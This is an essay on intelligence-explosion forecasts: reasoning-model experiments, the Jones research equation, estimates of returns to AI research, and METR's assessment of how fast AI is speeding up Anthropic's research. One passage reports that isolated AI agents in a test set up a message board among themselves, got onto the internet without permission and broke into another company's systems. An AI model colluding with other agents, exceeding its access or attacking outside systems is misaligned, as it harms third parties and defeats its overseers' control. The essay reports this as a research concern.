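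Even so, we know that sharing knowledge leads to greater intelligence under a very wide range of conditions. A single system improving itself has no comparable track record, and the programs that have come closest to doing so, such as EURISKO, soon stalled.

### Arguments inside one model

The newest evidence that Evans and colleagues cite comes from an experiment that two of them helped run. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long "chain of thought" before they answer. They gave 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and other areas to two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to several ordinary models.

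Another language model then read the chains of thought and counted moves typical of conversation, such as answering one's own question, switching to another viewpoint or disagreeing. After adjusting for length, Kim and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, to ask and answer questions, and 21 points more likely to switch viewpoint. In one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 interrupted itself to point out that a molecule wasn't benzene, while DeepSeek-V3 continued without interruption to a wrong answer.

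To test whether the conversation helps, Kim and colleagues changed the internal activity of a smaller model based on DeepSeek-R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into thousands of features, and chose a feature that is active on exclamations of surprise such as "Oh!". They then gave the model 1,024 number puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. One answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Turning up the feature raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 percent. The model's reasoning also contained more internal disagreement and more checks of its work.

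Turning the feature the other way made all four kinds of conversational move rarer, but accuracy fell only to 23.8 percent. If the model's usual performance depended heavily on its inner conversation, suppressing that conversation should have lowered accuracy more. Extra arguing seems to have helped this model a lot, while the arguing it already did contributed fairly little.

Kim and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on the same kind of puzzle, rewarding it for correct answers and tidy formatting. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 percent, and questions and disagreements became more common although the training didn't directly reward them. In another test, they first taught models to imitate either dialogues or monologues that reached correct answers. After 40 steps of further training, the dialogue version of Qwen scored about 38 percent and the monologue version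 28. The gap was wider for a small Llama model, whose dialogue version scored 40 percent after 150 steps, compared with 18 for the monologue version. The dialogues mainly helped Qwen learn faster, since a version with no such preparation eventually caught up.

Evans and colleagues overstate their evidence when they write that this conversational structure "causally accounts" for reasoning models' advantage on hard problems. Their causal experiments used small models and mostly number puzzles, and none intervened on DeepSeek-R1 itself.

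Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the chains of thought contain many minds or one mind arguing with itself. They had a language model count the "perspectives" in each chain, and it identified five in the chemistry example. To check this method, they tried it on transcripts of real debates, where it assigned words to the right speaker 82 percent of the time with two speakers and 69 percent with four. Because every debate had at least two people, this test can't show how many speakers the method would find in the notes of one person thinking hard. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 444*, takes the findings to mean that a model has to represent other perspectives, or even other minds, to solve hard problems.

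The voices are better described as one mind arguing with itself, because they share the same weights and can all read the same text, so none has evidence that the others lack. Human groups benefit from disagreement partly because their members know different things. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that an intelligence explosion needs many minds. It may even support the view that one AI could improve itself, since a model that can get some of the benefits of debate on its own has less need for other models.

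### Better brains and perfect copies

The human precedent is harder to apply to AI partly because developers can improve the "brain" itself, and culture has always needed a brain able to carry it. In Derex and Boyd's game, a human working alone scored nearly twice as much as six bots sharing everything they found. Intelligence helped more than sharing in this game, and having both was far better than having either alone. This contrasts with Henrich's remark, quoted by History News Network, that for making complex tools it is "better to be social than smart".

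Defenders of the many-minds view can answer that the bots were unusually stupid, since they tried combinations at random. Today's AI models are much more capable than that. Defenders can also argue that culture helped produce the brain in the first place. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* describes a computer simulation in which useful skills favour larger brains, which can then hold more skills. Once people had modern brains, culture greatly increased what they could do without further improvements to the brain. Derex and Boyd note that big increases in the complexity of technology came well after anatomically modern humans appeared.

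This is a good argument that culture is more than a side issue, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's question of what happens when the brain improves too. In the simulation, growth runs away because both sides of the loop can change, as they can in AI.

AIs can also copy what they know directly, without the waste that Yudkowsky blamed on speech. A developer can duplicate an AI exactly, including its memory, and copies of the same model can pool the adjustments that training makes to their weights. In Henrich's equation, this corresponds to a lower α. If α is zero, the population threshold falls below one, so a single learner could keep everything it knew and go on improving, as long as its attempts still varied. The main reason people need a large population to retain hard skills would then not apply to AIs.

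Copying preserves discoveries but doesn't produce them, and sharing everything at once may hinder new discoveries. In the totem game, every player in the partly connected groups built a totem, compared with 87 percent of players in the fully connected groups, although average scores were similar. Derex and Boyd later asked groups to find the best ingredients for a virtual remedy, and the partly connected groups were better at finding new combinations. *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence* explains that such groups maintain a wider range of solutions, which gives them more to recombine.

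Easy sharing also trades off against variety. Copies of one model can exchange almost everything, but they start with the same knowledge and tend to have the same blind spots. Different models can learn more from each other, but they can't simply merge their weights, so they have to share through text, code and other things both can read. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much a group of identical models can gain from working together, beyond getting through more work at once. A developer could try to create variety among copies by giving them different experiences or limiting what they see of each other's work. If that succeeds, one company would have many of the advantages of a society.

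## Copies of one AI as a research workforce

Most current forecasts of an intelligence explosion take the workforce view. In these forecasts, a company trains a model that can do AI research about as well as its staff can, then runs as many copies as its chips allow. The copies split up the work, much as human researchers do, but they all have the same weights and one owner decides what they work on.

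The copies can do ordinary research without rewriting themselves, such as proposing a change to the way models learn, testing it on a small model and keeping it if it helps. The company then trains a better model with the new methods and replaces its whole AI staff with copies of that model, which no employer can do with people. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be among the first jobs that AI takes over completely. The work is mostly digital, success is often easy to measure, and AI companies have better data on their own work than anyone else.

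Tom Davidson gave this view an early mathematical form in 2023 with his "compute-centric framework", which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) counts among the founding works of the subject. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, then brought the idea to a much wider audience. Its fictional company builds a "superhuman coder" and soon runs 200,000 copies, which speed up research on algorithms about fourfold. The copies then help build a "superhuman AI researcher", which can also do the parts of AI research beyond coding.

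The timing in such scenarios comes mostly from dividing the time people would need without AI help by how much AI speeds up research. Suppose people alone would need five years to get from the coder to the researcher. If research goes four times as fast, this takes 15 months, or less if the speed-up grows along the way. By the end of 2025, the scenario's expected dates had moved back by a few years, but its mechanism had not changed.

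The copies may not all pursue the company's goals, though forecasters usually assume they will. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 of its AI agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. So an AI workforce can start cooperating without being asked, and for ends its owner didn't choose.

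### How many researchers fit on the chips

Training a leading model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so once training is over, the same chips could run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. This estimate comes from Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies rapid AI progress. They expected the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years, because it rises as models get bigger.

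Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the workforce more directly. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models generated an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, so Chan and colleagues count this as one researcher's working day. By that measure, the chips could supply a staff of 20 million. They allow for an error of about ten times in either direction, but even the low end of two million is far more than the thousands of researchers that leading AI companies employ.

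This estimate measures how much text the chips can produce, and a day of a copy's text may be worth less than a day of an expert's work. It assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's models, and that the AI researchers could use all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, including the part that serves customers. Eth and Davidson point out that the first AI able to do the whole job might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

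That would still roughly double the research staff of a leading company, and the automated workforce would grow as the software became more efficient. Chan and colleagues estimate that efficiency gains at today's pace would multiply it a hundredfold over months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

### When the feedback speeds up

A huge staff would speed up AI progress, but progress wouldn't necessarily keep getting faster. Eth and Davidson show the difference with a toy model in which all progress comes from writing research papers.

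Suppose one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the easy ideas are then gone, the next doubling might take six papers and the one after that 18. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write 18. The workforce keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last, so there is no intelligence explosion.

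Now suppose that each doubling of the staff takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. The second doubling takes three papers, which two researchers finish in a month and a half. Each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, so infinitely many of them fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the doublings speed up only if the number of papers needed less than doubles each time the staff doubles.

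### The research equation

Forecasters usually put this in terms of an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

Ȧ = δL^λA^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, which here means the efficiency of AI software, and Ȧ is the speed at which it improves. L is the amount of research labour, and δ sets how productive each researcher is. The equation has two exponents that matter:

- **λ (lambda) is the parallel penalty.** If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate work and spend time coordinating. A *lower* λ therefore means a bigger penalty.
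- **β (beta) measures diminishing returns to ideas.** If β is 0, a field that has doubled its technology improves twice as fast as before with the same staff, so its percentage growth holds steady. If β is 1, the speed stays the same and percentage growth halves.

Existing technology belongs on the right-hand side because ideas don't wear out or run short. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* gives the example of a firm building a second factory. The firm needs more workers and machines, but it doesn't need to invent the assembly line again.

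Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

Ȧ/A = δL^λA^(−β)

With a fixed human staff, L is constant. If β is above zero, the growth rate falls as A rises, so progress is slower than exponential. Jones explained the steady growth of modern economies by arguing that better technology had supported more people, and so more researchers.

AI makes the link between technology and researchers much tighter. If better software halves the compute that one AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many. So AI labour equals the compute for running researchers, C, times the efficiency of the software:

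L = CA

This leaves out human researchers, who by then would make up a small part of the total. Ord notes that Solomonoff, and later the roboticist Hans Moravec, used the same step long before the economists did. Putting CA in place of L in Jones's equation gives

Ȧ = δ(CA)^λA^(1−β) = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

If the company buys no more chips, everything in front of the last A is constant, and the equation reduces to the growth law from the first section, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential when r is above 1, which happens when λ is larger than β. Each doubling of A doubles the staff, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also makes further ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β.

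Much of the literature divides the two exponents and calls the ratio λ/β the "returns to research". (Many papers also call this ratio r, but it is a different number from the exponent in the growth law.) The ratio is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, so the test for an explosion is the same.

### Three worked cases

Suppose the first doubling of A takes 12 months. The growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β) with each doubling, so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

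| λ | β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 7% longer | 14 years | never gets there |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 7% shorter | 7.5 years | about 15 years |
| 1 | 0.5 | 29% shorter | 3.3 years | about 3.4 years |

With λ at 0.6, for example, each doubling takes 2^(−0.1), or 0.933, times as long as the one before. The times add up to 12 ÷ (1 − 0.933), or about 179 months.

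The bottom row describes a company that uses every efficiency gain to make its researchers think faster, rather than to add more of them. With no new researchers, there is no extra duplication, so researchers who think twice as fast finish everything in half the time. This assumes that all they do is think, since faster thinking doesn't shorten a week-long experiment. But it shows that λ depends partly on how the company uses its gains, so the same improvement in software could produce an explosion within four years or within 15.

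The top two rows are on opposite sides of the threshold, but their growth would be hard to tell apart at first. The second doubling would take 12.9 months with λ at 0.4 and 11.2 months with λ at 0.6. Any real measurement of AI progress is noisy enough to hide that difference, so a company could be some years into an explosion before it could detect one in its data.

Progress below the threshold can also be very fast if it starts fast. Eth and Davidson imagine that full automation initially cuts the software's doubling time to one month and that returns to research are only 0.7, so each doubling takes about 35 percent longer than the last. The software still improves 32-fold in about ten months. For people living through it, the starting speed could matter more than whether AI research is above or below the threshold.

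### How quickly ideas get harder to find

There is little doubt that β is above zero. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues collected the best-known evidence in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Their most famous example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. By 2014, maintaining that pace took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found the same pattern in farming and medicine. Asterisk's essay disputes the general conclusion.

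Under the research equation, the 18-fold figure fits with an intelligence explosion, though people sometimes take it as evidence against one. When technology grows at a steady rate, the growth in researchers must exactly offset ideas getting harder to find, so λ/β equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. This is the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of effort. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers doubled just over four times, which gives returns of about 5, far above the threshold.

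Eth and Davidson report similar figures from Davidson's earlier work, about 7 for computing hardware over the long run and about 5 for the graphics chips on which AI runs, though both may be too high. So a feedback loop can be strong enough to cause an explosion even when returns diminish strongly. The chip industry had no such explosion because its products didn't do the research, so doubling the number of transistors didn't double the number of chip engineers.

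These figures don't apply directly when the stock of chips is fixed. Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom and colleagues measured effort by research spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. In a software explosion, only the labour would grow, so the returns would be lower.

### Estimates for software

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho made some of the first careful estimates for software in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). They compared the rate at which programs in five fields had improved with the growth in research effort. Their central values below are as reported by Eth and Davidson.

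| Field | Returns to research (λ/β) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | not given |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs that check whether a logical formula can be true) | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

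Four of the five central values are above 1, but three of those have ranges that go well below it. The value for chess, the field with the best data, is below 1. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, a leading chess program, and found a statistically significant link between effort and progress. Even this is only weak evidence that the effort caused the progress, since a program that is improving quickly may attract more people to work on it. Erdil and colleagues also warn that dividing one growth rate by the other, as in the chip example above, probably overstates the returns in chess by a lot.

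*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) added language models, the kind of AI most likely to do the research. Its central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models range from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models is the highest, and its entire 90 percent range is above 1.

Ho and Whitfill themselves don't put much trust in these numbers. They counted published papers to estimate research effort, but papers on language are a poor measure of the work behind language models. For example, the transformer, the design behind most of today's models, uses residual connections, which owe a lot to computer vision. If the effort they missed grew more slowly than the effort they counted, the true returns are higher. They also had to assume that software improved at a constant rate.

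Their other method uses OpenAI's staff numbers and compute spending from 2022 to 2025, and the result is less favourable to an explosion. By their figures, the combined input grew slightly faster than software efficiency, which puts returns just under 1. Cunningham and colleagues get almost exactly 1, because they estimate that software efficiency and research input both grew about threefold a year. But they had no data on how companies divide their research budgets, so their figure for research input is partly a guess.

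Most of these studies measure the compute needed to *train* a model, whereas L = CA concerns the compute needed to *run* an AI researcher, and nobody knows whether the returns are similar. The data also come from years when companies kept buying more chips, and some of the gains may have depended on that. Ho and Whitfill estimate that all their figures would fall by about two thirds, to below 1, if the compute for experiments were held fixed. On the other hand, most estimates could be too low because they leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as giving a model better tools.

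Eth and Davidson try to combine all this into one estimate. They start with returns of about 1 to 4, counting gains in both AI's capabilities and its efficiency, then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed stock of chips. This seems a fair summary of the evidence, but it doesn't tell us whether there would be an explosion, because their adjustments for factors nobody has measured are about as large as the disagreement they are trying to settle.

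Even an exact value for λ/β wouldn't tell us how fast an explosion would go, because the speed depends on λ minus β. Chan and colleagues' figure of a tenfold acceleration in 17 months uses averages from Ho and Whitfill's estimates, with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01. A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the staff more than doubles the pace of progress, the opposite of a parallel penalty. If the ratio stays the same, a tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months with a λ of 1 and about 44 months with a λ of 0.5. We can infer only the ratio from steady past growth, so forecasts of the speed have less evidence behind them than forecasts of whether an explosion would happen at all.

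### When the company can buy more chips

The calculation so far holds compute fixed to show what software can do alone. A real company would also buy chips, and better AI would help it pay for them and perhaps design them.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these loops in one model. Progress in one field of research can speed up others, as when better chips help software researchers and better software helps chip designers. There is also a financial loop, since a richer economy can pay for more research. Growth becomes explosive if all the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if the software loop alone is not.

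In one simple simulation, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and just 5 percent of the work in other sectors. The model reaches infinity within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that three of the loops, each acting alone, would keep progress accelerating: about 50 percent for better software, 65 percent for better chip technology, and 80 percent for making more chips. These are judgements rather than measurements. Software is the fastest loop, but by these estimates it is the least likely to sustain acceleration by itself.

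Cunningham and colleagues point out that the loop through money can run inside one company, even if the whole economy doesn't grow. The company's better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips, so in the research equation, C would rise along with A. A workforce of copies would then grow like a firm that hires more staff out of its profits, except that the new staff would already know everything the old staff know.

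### More labour without more intelligence

The worked cases show what Ord means by a labour explosion. After ten doublings of A, the company has 1,024 times as many researchers as it started with, each exactly as able as the first.

Modellers who count copies don't have to measure intelligence, and L = CA becomes almost true by definition. But this approach works only if extra copies are always useful. Ho and Whitfill note that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could barely stay on topic, would probably change very little.

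Ord partly defends the models by treating them as a rough lower bound. An AI workforce could work on making researchers better as well as cheaper, and the best plan would presumably include both. If more copies alone are enough for an explosion, copies that also get smarter should be more than enough. The argument holds only if extra copies contribute as much as the equation implies. If a research problem is too hard for the AI, a million copies may fail at it just as one did, and the lower bound is then too high.

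Two analyses account for intelligence by converting it into a number of workers. Eth and Davidson count a gain in ability as one "doubling" of the software if it adds as much mental output as running twice as many copies. Chan and colleagues assume that when training becomes twice as efficient, the more capable model that results is worth twice as many researchers, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". Both approaches leave the mathematics unchanged, but they don't remove the difficulty of deciding how many ordinary researchers a brilliant one is worth.

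The answer could change the forecasts greatly in either direction. If small gains in ability make a researcher far more productive, the feedback is stronger than any count of copies suggests. But Ho and Whitfill also think intelligence has probably grown much more slowly than efficiency. If so, a model that tracked intelligence would start from slower progress and give a lower estimate of the returns to research.

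## What has been measured inside AI companies

Most estimates of how strongly AI feeds back into AI research rely on public data, because the companies keep the more useful figures private. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, let METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most direct measurement so far. METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI is now the main reason. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of METR's argument.

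### About twice as fast

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, with a combined effort of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models. METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

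The main estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. On this index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval understates the uncertainty. When METR varied its analysis method, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR wrote that it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3. The result also depends on models the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, with progress otherwise continuing at its old pace. Adding the recent internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and makes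 that reading much harder to defend.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make part of the acceleration an illusion, or that other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. The best models also now get nearly everything right on many of the benchmarks, so further improvement is hard to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difficulty with public models, whose research abilities are getting harder to measure as they improve.

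METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Other factors probably mattered more when progress first picked up in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and its details of bottlenecks and forecasts, saying the information "could accelerate other AI developers". Readers therefore mostly have to trust METR on the 80 percent figure.

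METR had some reasons to be gentle with Anthropic. One member of its team had been discussing a job there and declined an offer, and METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions. It isn't obvious which way this would bias the number, because a high figure makes Anthropic look technically impressive but also puts the company closer to a danger threshold it set for itself.

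Anthropic's safety policy treats progress as "dramatically accelerated" when it is twice as fast as the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much, and when AI is plausibly the reason. In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, Anthropic called it plausible that it had passed that mark. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

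The speed-up surprised some of the people who follow AI progress most closely. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected AI progress to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year. In a 2025 METR study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, while skilled general forecasters gave 8 percent.

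### How much of the work AI does

Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic adds to its software, according to company figures reported by Tom's Hardware. On the hardest and vaguest coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76 percent of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. All of these figures are Anthropic's own, and nobody has audited them.

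Writing code is only part of research, and people can write more of it without discovering more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were each producing eight times as many lines of code a day as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied standard economic models to the eightfold rise. All of them imply that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's total output if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. The result depends heavily on the assumption about conciseness, because an AI can produce extra text with almost no effort.

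Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 announcement that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. A share can't exceed 100 percent, so it must have started at 1 percent or less. We don't know how much less, so by July coding models could have been using most of OpenAI's research compute or only a small part of it.

Anthropic also compared its models with human researchers at judging what to do next in an AI research project. Its 2025 models made the better choice half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time.

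Surveys are less reliable than any of this. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong people had been before. In METR's trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. METR (2026) thinks AI was probably making programmers faster by early 2026, but its follow-up trial couldn't measure by how much. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and some programmers ran several AI agents at once, which made their hours hard to count.

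Anthropic's staff reported a much larger gain of about four times with Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would do just as well without any AI assistance if its technical staff could instead do all their work, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The claim sounds much less likely in those terms, and the article's author doubted it.

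METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life". Cunningham and colleagues report that current models usually beat people who have between 8 and 40 hours to optimise something, but often fail at complicated debugging. They also cite four attempts to have AI do research by itself, in which it chose problems poorly and carried out the work poorly. An earlier study had found that experts rated AI's research ideas highly compared with human ones, so having a promising idea is apparently easier for AI than turning it into a sound result.

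### Doubling progress takes more than doubling the researchers' speed

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled Anthropic's pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic.

1. A model's capability depends on both training compute and software. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows a range of two to three times.
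2. Software progress in turn depends on both research labour and compute for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so progress rises with the square root of labour. Making software progress two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times the labour.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the new pace, the labour needed to sustain it would be higher still, perhaps ten times.

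Cotra compares this to a bubble in which Anthropic's researchers live through ten days for each day outside. That is more useful than having ten times as many people, because they would get in one another's way. When asked informally, Anthropic's staff now estimate their speed-up at about twelve times, close to what the argument implies.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because self-reports have tended to be too high and the calculation could have given a wide range of results. The calculation also assumes that compute for experiments grew no faster than before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks this is unlikely. A company whose researchers have become much more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips for testing ideas. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but experiments have a separate compute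 budget.

Tadepalli borrows a model from Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI makes labour three times as productive and the company triples its research compute to match, software progress becomes three times as fast. Without the extra compute, it would be only 1.8 times as fast. When Tadepalli allows for a matching increase in compute, AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration drops from 80 percent to less than half.

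I think METR and Tadepalli may differ mainly in how they attribute the gains. If Anthropic assigned more chips to research because AI had made its researchers faster, AI is still the underlying cause of the gain from those chips. But in a software intelligence explosion the stock of chips stays fixed, so gains that depend on extra chips shouldn't count, and Tadepalli's lower share is the relevant one.

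### When the loop sustains itself

A company can speed up greatly without being close to an intelligence explosion. In September 2026, seven weeks before METR's assessment, Cunningham and colleagues published a test to distinguish the two, which asks whether AI progress would keep accelerating if outside inputs such as human staff and training compute stopped growing.

Their test uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. To get the strength of the whole loop, multiply the elasticities along it. The acceleration sustains itself if

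returns to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The product works like k in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor: below 1, the effect of each improvement dies away.

Cunningham and colleagues put the returns to research, the ratio λ/β from the research equation, at about 1. They measure capability with the ECI, counting one point as one unit on a logarithmic scale. Among existing models, multiplying training compute by e (about 2.7) goes with a rise of roughly 6.5 ECI points. If better algorithms help as much as more compute does, the elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency is also about 6.5.

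Nobody has measured the response of effort to capability well, so they calculate how large it would have to be:

1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

For algorithmic progress to keep its pace, a model that scores one point higher must add about 15 percent to the company's research effort. One point is the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. If algorithms become twice as efficient, AI gains about 4.5 points, and at 15 percent a point the company's research effort roughly doubles. With returns to research of 1, that is just enough for the next doubling of efficiency to arrive as quickly as the last.

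For the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. At that time there was no convincing evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff had since reported working four times as fast. If the gain built up evenly over those points, then each was worth

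ln 4 ÷ 16 = 1.386 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.087

or about 9 percent. (The logarithm is there because the gains compound.) The whole loop then has a strength of 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms would add roughly half again to research effort, when the company needs twice the effort to keep up the pace.

Even 9 percent is probably too high. Staff reported the fourfold gain themselves, and it covers only their labour, while research effort also includes the chips that run experiments. If labour gets the 0.55 weight that Greenblatt gives it, the estimate falls to about 5 percent. The calculation also combines figures for two different models, the fourfold gain for Mythos Preview and the 16 points for Opus 4.8.

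But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add much more per point than the first ones did. Cunningham and colleagues think so, noting that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The threshold is no firmer than the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, but they list other estimates as well. Keeping the rest of their numbers the same gives these results:

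| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research | Extra effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

In the bottom row, the threshold is below 9 percent and the loop already sustains itself. I wouldn't put much weight on that row, because research effort has probably been growing faster than threefold too, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI's hundredfold rise in the share of compute for AI coders suggests this. Still, the conclusion that the loop doesn't yet sustain itself isn't strong if one plausible substitution can reverse it.

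Another way to estimate the uncertain elasticity makes an explosion look further off. Cunningham and colleagues show that the elasticity should equal the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by a number for the value of better models relative to more copies. Older data put that number between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, a company would have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold, and at 0.15 even the whole budget wouldn't quite be enough. No company publishes the share it actually spends this way.

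### What the newer figures change

Anthropic's staff now report a twelvefold speed-up, three times the figure Cunningham and colleagues used. Dividing ln 12 by the same 16 points gives 15.5 percent per point, just over the threshold. But this calculation isn't fair, because the staff were describing newer internal models, which presumably score higher than Opus 4.8. If those models are 24 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of 16, each point is worth about 10 percent. Counting labour as only part of research effort lowers this to about 6 percent.

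The recent change is more informative than the average. Going from four times to twelve is a threefold gain, which would meet the 15 percent test if Anthropic's models improved by fewer than about 7 points between the two reports, or fewer than about 4 after the same correction for labour. Anthropic could easily check this with the scores of its internal models, though the calculation would still rely on numbers its employees had guessed.

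METR's own estimate can't settle the matter. It compares the average pace in two periods, so it shows that progress became faster, but not that it is still getting faster. The estimate could also be 1.9 for a company that adopted good coding agents once and gained nothing more from later models. Anthropic's staff and research compute were probably growing too, but the test is about what would happen if they weren't.

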